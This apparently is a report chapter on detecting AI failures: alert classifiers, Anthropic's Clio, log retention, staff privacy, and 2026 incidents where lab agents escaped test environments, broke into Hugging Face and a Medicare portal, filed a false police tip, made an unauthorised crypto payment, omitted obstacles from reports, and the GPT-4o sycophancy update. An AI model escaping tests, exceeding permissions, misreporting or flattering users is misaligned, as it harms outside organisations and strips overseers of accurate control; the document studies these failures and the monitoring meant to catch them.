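Developers can raise the cut-off, which removes false alerts but also some true ones. They can also add a second, slower check, as in the arrangement that Sidhu and colleagues describe. If the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 658 true and 500 false alerts remain, so 57% are real, but the number of missed failures rises from 38 to about 111. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a CV that causes an error in one check may well cause an error in the other.

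Someone still has to review the remaining alerts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of alerts burden reviewers, and that balancing sensitivity against this burden may get harder as systems grow. A reviewer who has dismissed thirteen false alerts in a row may not look carefully at the fourteenth. The burden also depends on scale. A council with 20,000 conversations a month would get about 214 alerts from the original classifier, of which 15 would be real. The share of false alerts would be just as high, but one person could check them all in about 18 hours.

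Alerts are also more reliable when failures are common. If 5% of answers are wrong, 83% of the same classifier's alerts are real. But common failures include plausible factual errors like the officer's, and the classifier is unlikely to catch 95% of those.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Classifiers look for problems that somebody has thought of. Anthropic built Clio partly to find the others. Analysts use it to see what large numbers of people are doing with Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe the process:

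1. Claude goes through each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
2. Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into clusters of near neighbours. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
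4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, based on a sample of the summaries. A further automated check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters into broader groups, which analysts explore on a map or as a tree.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that an automated review of 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. At that price a company could review every conversation instead of a sample.

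To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about dangerous or unethical topics, which the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and summarising the test conversations. They also checked real conversations by hand and found that 96% of 200 summaries were accurate and that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. In a privacy audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

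These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but they don't show whether Clio can separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests did not cover questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, and that nobody should cite the accuracy figures in support of findings on those subjects.

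### What aggregation hides

Suppose the officer had used a personal Claude account to ask about the notice period. Claude might summarise the conversation as "the user wants to know how to end a software contract". That summary would join many similar ones in a cluster about understanding contracts, and an analyst would see how large the cluster was. The analyst would not see the mistake in the answer, because the summary written in the first step describes only the request.

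An analyst could ask a different question, such as whether the assistant made an error. Claude would then have to recognise the error, and enough similar errors would have to be grouped together to meet the minimum cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones, and that it cannot prove that something is absent. It also has trouble with long conversations, because a summary may leave out some of the requests. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster.

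Claude can also report too many errors. If the question requires it to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial. Cluster labels then exaggerate these problems further, partly because Clio's prompts favour clear descriptions of harm. In Anthropic's examples, ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats becomes "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends first sorting conversations into fixed categories with a classifier, which brings back the problem of false alerts.

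Clio works best on patterns that only become visible across many accounts. In one case it revealed a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff then ran Clio to look for problems they had not predicted.

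In these safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. The published cases mostly concern misuse by customers. Laboratories also use AI models to review the actions of their own agents, where the main concern is the model's conduct.

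Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people were delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, such as ending a contract. Wrong answers could therefore do damage in many conversations, but the finding doesn't show how often they did.

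The pilot also showed that the tool's mistakes are harder to find when nobody can read the conversations. The wording of a question can change the results a lot, but the rule that protects users' privacy prevents anyone from checking the underlying text to see whether a category is misleading. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

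### Who holds which logs

The council may not be able to review its conversations. If it uses a software company's contract-management program, and the program sends the officer's question to an AI developer's model, then the council, the software company and the AI developer each hold part of the record.

| Organisation | Likely to have | Likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The prompt and answer for a limited time, classifier scores, the model version | What the officer did with the answer |
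| Application vendor | The instructions it added, the documents its program retrieved, the officer's clicks | The developer's classifier scores, the eventual cost |
| Council (the deployer) | The signed contract, emails, complaints, the invoice | The full prompt, changes to the model |

The invoice shows that something went wrong, but it may arrive a year after the question. The vendor's records may show that the program retrieved an old contract, and the developer's records show whether the model misread the text it received. An investigator needs all three to know which organisation should fix the fault.

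By then, the developer has probably deleted its copy. When other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm, and approved customers can have their content left out.

That last arrangement, known as zero data retention, appeals to hospitals and law firms, but it leaves the developer with no conversations to review later, so any check has to happen while the system is handling the request. For these customers, OpenAI has announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect harmful patterns without showing staff the content. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company makes an exception to deletion for images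 flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because it has a legal duty to report such material.

Business customers are also missing from most of what Anthropic publishes. The 2024 Clio research left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and so did the 2026 pilot. Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, and published none of the results. A council with an enterprise contract can't assume that the developer is looking for its errors, and may have paid extra for terms that prevent this.

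Logs are also difficult to share. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even inside one company, the records of a single request may be scattered across many servers. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed eleven AI developers' published safety frameworks and found that six explicitly described monitoring outputs. The other five were vague about it, though those developers may do more than they publish.

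Customers can solve some of this when they buy the software. The council could ask the vendor to give each request a single reference number that appears in every organisation's logs, and to keep its own records for at least as long as a contract's notice cycle. Neither step requires the vendor to share anyone else's data.

### Is this surveillance of staff?

Employees tell an AI assistant things they would not put in an email to their manager. They ask it to explain a policy they should already know, help them recover from a mistake or word a request for sick leave. The log records who made each request and when. An employer who opens it to look for the assistant's wrong answers can just as easily look for weak employees, so staff have good reason to object.

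Removing names only partly protects people's privacy. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' warning that timestamps and activity details can still identify a person. Grouping conversations, as Clio does, protects people better when there are millions of conversations. In a procurement team of twelve, a minimum of 20 users per cluster would hide everything, while a minimum of three would hide very little.

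Researchers disagree about how well grouping protects privacy, even on a large scale. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted. Specialists at Imperial College London, given two weeks by Anthropic, could not identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers the stronger kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Neither offers much reassurance to an employer with a small staff and a simpler tool.

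Another defence of log review is that records such as Copilot's audit log exist anyway. An organisation that refuses to search them for faulty answers can still use them in a disciplinary case, but they do nothing for safety. This is a fair objection to employers who keep logs and claim to protect privacy by not checking them. It doesn't justify routine reading, which intrudes much more than storage does.

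Tamkin and colleagues accept that some people may find Clio invasive, and respond mainly by being open about how it works. Sidhu and colleagues recommend either informed consent or rigorous anonymisation, along with a record of where the data goes and why. An employer owes its staff at least openness about how it monitors them. Consent is worth less at work than elsewhere, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

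If conversations are completely anonymous, a reviewer who finds the answer "30 days" can't identify the officer who needs to be warned before the notice goes out late. Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections in safety investigations for much the same reason. A workable compromise is to replace names with codes in the conversations reviewers see, and to have someone outside the officer's chain of management keep the list that matches codes to names. That person could contact the officer about the contract, while managers would learn only that the tool misreads notice periods.

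The employer has a selfish reason to keep such a promise, because staff who believe their questions may count against them can switch to personal accounts. The people least sure of their work would probably switch first, and they are also the most likely to rely on a wrong answer.

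## How AI laboratories discovered misbehaviour by their own agents

AI laboratories can review their own agents' behaviour in tests more easily than employers can review AI use at work, because they own the computers, can keep full records of each run, and don't have employees' personal information in the logs. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI took weeks or months in 2026 to discover that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies have since published enough dates to show where much of the delay occurred.

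Most of the cases happened in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off so that researchers could measure what a model could do, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. They are better evidence about detection, because the companies had more logs and more expert staff than almost any deployer will have.

### Three intrusions, then a fourth

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the second day of the review, staff had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real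 organisation's systems.

In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a closed network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's web application.

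The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, so Anthropic took roughly three to four months to discover it, and started looking only because of a competitor's accident. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry of Python software, had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but PyPI had no obvious way of knowing that it came from an AI laboratory's test. Anthropic learned of the package only from its own review.

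In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The July review missed it because Anthropic had used an AI-assisted search to choose which runs to check, and the search left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. The January transcript was therefore not reviewed until August, when staff found it while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The earlier count of three incidents in 141,006 runs covers only the runs reviewed, and their large number gives no assurance about the runs that the search left out.

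Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken a person about 767,000 hours at five minutes per transcript.

The second search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A search that catches only 70% of such intrusions would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first scan also selected only transcripts with signs of internet access, so the search could reveal little about misbehaviour that stayed inside the test environment.

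### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed less severe misbehaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case from 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In another case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website that Anthropic did not name, but it submitted them.

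Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. It is not known when Anthropic found the tip, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time it spent finding the tip and how much it spent deciding what to do.

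The tip had been marked as spam. That limited the damage, but it also left the people best placed to notice a false tip with no reason to ask where it came from.

### Alarms that OpenAI did not act on

Anthropic's cases stayed unnoticed because hardly anyone was looking. At OpenAI, staff and alarms detected early signs before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the tests continued. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

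- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed the crash of an internal service. The security team found a break-in, closed the routes it knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.
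- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer.
- **19 July:** An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of them from its own investigation.

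OpenAI took nine days after the 11 July break-in to learn that its agents were responsible, which is respectable for a complicated intrusion. But the team's observation in late May came about eight weeks before that discovery, so the company had useful information and did not get it to the right people. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the agents' message board and its importance. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

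The evaluation asked agents to find and exploit security flaws, so staff would expect it to set off security alarms, which helps explain the decision on 27 June. Tracing an alarm to a known test probably made it look harmless. A deployer could make the same mistake with an agent that has permission to send email or delete files, because a log of an unauthorised deletion looks much like a log of an authorised one.

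OpenAI was also partly lucky to get the alert on 19 July. It concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without the alert, OpenAI might have had to wait to hear from Hugging Face, whose investigators had also found an OpenAI server name.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's list

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

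OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, since by then OpenAI knew which portal its agent had entered. In the email, OpenAI offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. But it sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covers the prime minister's public announcement.

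OpenAI also publishes a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. They ranged from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases added most recently all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

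In one of the four cases, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test on 26 June and made a payment from it without permission. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. An automated grader, a second AI model that checked whether the agent had completed a research task, marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. It did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data.

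Outsiders found some of the traces left by agents. Independent researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had made to a German programming wiki, starting in mid-May. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* credits the discovery to two people who searched the internet. That headline may be an overstatement, because OpenAI already knew about the edits and how it found out is unknown. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had not disclosed the edits because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reported on other affected websites. One clue was a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting a single campus news page tens of thousands of times.

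### Measuring the delay

The table counts the delay to the laboratory's own discovery. The time until the affected organisation heard about the case is often much longer.

| Case | When it happened | How the laboratory found it | Laboratory's discovery | Affected party informed | Delay to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Gathering old transcripts for METR | August | By September, exact date unknown | At least 6 months |
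| Three other Claude intrusions | Earliest in April, others unknown | Review of old logs | 24 July | From 27 July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Live alarm about related activity, then comparison of evidence | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Review of old logs | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | Unknown | September | Unknown | 67 to 96 days |
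| False police tip | 18 July | Unknown | Unknown | 7 October | Unknown, at most 81 days |
| German wiki edits | From mid-May | Unknown | Weeks before outsiders published | Unknown | Unknown |

The live alarm has the shortest delay, but comparing average delays would be unfair. An alarm either catches a case quickly or misses it. The log reviews found cases that no alarm had caught, so their delays were bound to be long. Those delays also depended on when the reviews took place, and the reviews were clustered after the Hugging Face disclosure. If Anthropic had carried out the same review in May, the delay for its April intrusion would have been a few weeks.

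Any list of discovered cases also understates the typical delay, because the cases that take longest to find are missing from it. These missing cases can make agents seem to be improving when they are not. Suppose ten failures happen every month, and the laboratory finds five of them after one month and the other five after four. At the end of October, its list will show ten failures from June, five each from July, August and September, and none from October.

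OpenAI's list roughly fits this pattern, with most of its cases in May and June. There may well have been a real improvement too, since OpenAI has blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Readers can't separate the two explanations from the list alone. Publishing the discovery date of every case would let them compare how many failures from each month the company had found after, say, 60 days.

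METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. It relies mostly on public reports, and METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or catch.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent usually finishes a task with a message describing what it did. Collecting this message takes no extra work, and a busy manager may read nothing else. But the agent is reporting on its own work. If it misread a contract, it will report the misreading as fact, and it may not mention a step it skipped.

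*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, OpenAI's newest models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Two tests don't show that newer models are less candid in general. An omission also need not be an attempt to deceive, though the effect on the person relying on the model's report is the same.

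Suppose the council gives an agent 100 tasks and 10 run into an obstacle. The old model mentions seven of the obstacles and the new one mentions four.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles encountered | 10 | 10 |
| Obstacles reported | 7 | 4 |
| Obstacles left out | 3 | 6 |
| Share of problem-free reports that are wrong | 3 of 93 (3.2%) | 6 of 96 (6.3%) |

A manager who counts reported obstacles would see a fall of more than 40% and might congratulate the supplier.

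A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, often contains more than its final message. In the cryptocurrency case, that reasoning included the question of whether the model was allowed to make the payment. Anyone who read that line in June would have had good reason to stop the test. But written reasoning can also mislead. In July, Anthropic concluded that its three intrusions were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements.

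Anthropic had changed its mind after running experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to questions about possible harm, and was more likely to admit harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

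If an agent reports that it lacked permission or couldn't open a file, someone should therefore look into it, since checking takes little effort. The council learns very little from a report of no problems. Asking a second AI model to check the first is useful, but the checker can fail too. In the latest case on OpenAI's list, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

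### Stopping an action before it happens

Until this summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For misbehaviour the classifier recognises, this could cut detection time from months to seconds.

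Anthropic tested its monitors on intrusions it had already found. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers that protect customers using Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main cases, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Another new monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's account of its situation as true. The results are encouraging about catching a repeat of these events, but they are weaker evidence about catching new kinds of misbehaviour, because Anthropic built and tested the monitors with these cases in mind.

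A classifier that looks for escapes may not flag an agent that is allowed on the internet but submits a form it should have left alone. To catch that, the monitor would need a description of the task's limits. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state those limits in every prompt and to give them to the monitor.

Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use too long. It is tightening the rules for dismissing flags, so reviewers will probably spend more time on false alarms.

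### Outside evaluators with inside access

A company that investigates itself chooses which logs to search and how to describe the results. Both laboratories have responded by giving outsiders access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case and published their own report in August. For the four Claude intrusions, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

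Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that six METR staff have access similar to that of employees. The company compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

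OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report would expose an unfixed security flaw, but it also means customers learn about problems later. Readers may be unable to judge how much a redaction matters.

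The best evidence that outside access improves detection is Anthropic's fourth intrusion, which staff discovered because they had to assemble a more complete set of transcripts for METR. Outside testers can also find problems themselves. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by models in its own cybersecurity tests, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events identified there involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. (These events are separate from the 19 cases on OpenAI's own list.)

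### What a deployer can do with less

The council can't search 481 million transcripts, and it has no METR staff on site. It may not even have the logs. Anthropic found the January intrusion at least 182 days after it happened, and Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for only 180 days by default. OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach up to 54 days afterwards, by which time its 30-day compliance logs for business customers could have expired. To investigate an old fault reported by a supplier, the council needs to keep its agents' action logs for at least a year. Those logs can be much smaller than full transcripts, because a record of which emails the agent sent, which files it changed and who approved each action would often be enough.

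Some suppliers offer part of their own monitoring to customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in situations with serious consequences, such as deleting data or sending sensitive information. It can stop a conversation and send the customer an alert. The service has several gaps that a buyer should know about:

- It works after the fact, so the agent may already have sent the email. Stopping the conversation does not undo anything.
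- It doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for software developers. For some other requests it can send an alert but can't stop the agent automatically.
- The alert contains at most a category of concern, and sometimes no reason at all, for example when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. The customer has to work out what happened from its own records.
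- Customers have to set up the alerts for each project, and somebody has to read them.

OpenAI recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, and a small organisation probably gains more from this than from any alarm. If the software requires the officer to press "send" on the termination letter, and the agent has no other route to the mail system, the agent can't send the letter early.

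For everything else, the council can compare the agent's report with records that the agent did not write. If the agent reports that it drafted 12 letters and sent none, the council can check the mail server's log in a minute. If it reports checking 40 contracts, the document system will show how many files it opened. These comparisons need no expertise in AI and will expose many skipped steps and unauthorised actions, though they won't reveal whether the agent read a notice period correctly.

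The council should also expect to hear about some failures from strangers, and to be affected by other people's agents. Services Australia had an address for such warnings and staff who checked it daily, but still took five days to confirm the problem. A council whose only point of contact is a general enquiries inbox could easily take longer, or delete the message as spam.

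## Ratings and complaints from users and outsiders

Outsiders who spot a mistake in the council's work have no obligation to report it. Staff have little more obligation to rate an AI tool's output, and most never press the thumbs-down button it shows them.

### From a bad answer to a report that someone reads

A user flag helps only if the user notices the failure, cares enough to report it and finds where to do so, and if someone then reads the report. The officer who believes "30 days" doesn't notice the failure. Doctors who use an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, are more likely to notice an error because they heard what the patient said.

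*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors' written comments on an AI scribe in a large US hospital system. The app let doctors comment on any note. From June 2024 to October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. The researchers excluded 77 comments that had little bearing on safety. Of the other 390, 72 described medication problems, such as a misspelt drug name or a wrong dose.

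Some of the other 99% of notes may also have contained errors. As Dai, Huang and colleagues point out, a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. The correction protects that patient, but the hospital doesn't find out that the scribe made a mistake.

Organisations can also overlook comments they have received. The researchers used software to sort 467 comments by topic, and on the first attempt it put 148 of them into a leftover category called "noise", although they clearly described safety problems. A hospital that read only the other categories would have missed almost a third of the comments.

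### How many people respond, and who they are

Few companies publish how often users give feedback. These three rates have different denominators, so they are only roughly comparable:

| System | Type of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, a consumer chatbot | Heart reaction | About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
| Google's internal coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
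| AI scribe in a US hospital system | Written comment | 0.93% of appointments |

The Google figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which examined nine weeks of logs from 372 regular users. The rating buttons were beside every answer, so users were unlikely to have missed them. The researchers attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. At Google's rate, a team of 20 people who each ask 20 questions a week would produce two or three ratings a week in total.

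The people who respond are not a typical sample. In the hospital study, 415 of the 470 doctors never wrote a comment, while one doctor wrote 151, about a third of the total. Sleep medicine became its own category, with 17% of the safety comments, apparently because a single sleep specialist commented so often. The scribe may therefore be no worse at sleep medicine than at other specialties.

Ratings also contain little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research that found that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and short replies are noisy and mostly show only whether the user accepted or rejected an answer. A thumbs-down on "30 days" would not show whether the officer objected to the number or the tone.

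To get more feedback without asking users for it, Nam and colleagues had an AI model read each developer's next message for signs of pleasure or annoyance. It found one or the other in about 8% of messages, over 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings, and most of it was annoyance. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model on 75% of the messages, and on 85% of those in the negative group. This is an easy way to find conversations worth reading, but it still measures what users think of an answer, and they can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one.

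### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also use ratings to train their models, which can make a model worse in ways the ratings don't reveal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of good judgement. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

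At the stage of training where the trouble arose, the model writes several answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with *reward signals*, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

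OpenAI then tested the update. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to these concerns, and released the update.

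The testers were right about the model's manner, but they had only a feeling to go on, and nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test to measure it. The company's rules also gave such problems little weight, because the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. The average rating can also rise when many people enjoy a little flattery and a few get dangerous encouragement. Still, the case is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little.

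The rest happened quickly:

- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update to all ChatGPT users.
- **27 April (Sunday):** After two days of watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage.
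- **28 April (Monday):** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Meanwhile, users were posting examples online in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI says it was monitoring user feedback, among other things, but doesn't separate these public posts from ratings inside ChatGPT. The problem took about three days to detect, while some agent failures went unnoticed for months. Detection was faster partly because the problem affected a huge number of people at once and was easy to show in a screenshot.

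OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Less prominently, it promised to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance, and users who don't know that a model has changed are less likely to connect odd behaviour with an update.

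OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it's unclear from its account how much the ratings contributed. Meta tested the effect of user reactions more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how strongly the training favoured answers likely to earn a heart reaction. In a live test, the version with the strongest preference received 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its tone became more "bubbly" and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the preference was pushed too far, a model learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without helping users.

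Han and colleagues also found that the system that predicted hearts sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. They consider a milder version, which received 9.7% more hearts, a healthy balance. That may be right for a consumer chatbot, where hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and companionship. But an assistant in a procurement office is doing its job when it reports that it can't find the notice period, and that answer would probably get few hearts.

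### Users' ratings of conversations that could mislead them

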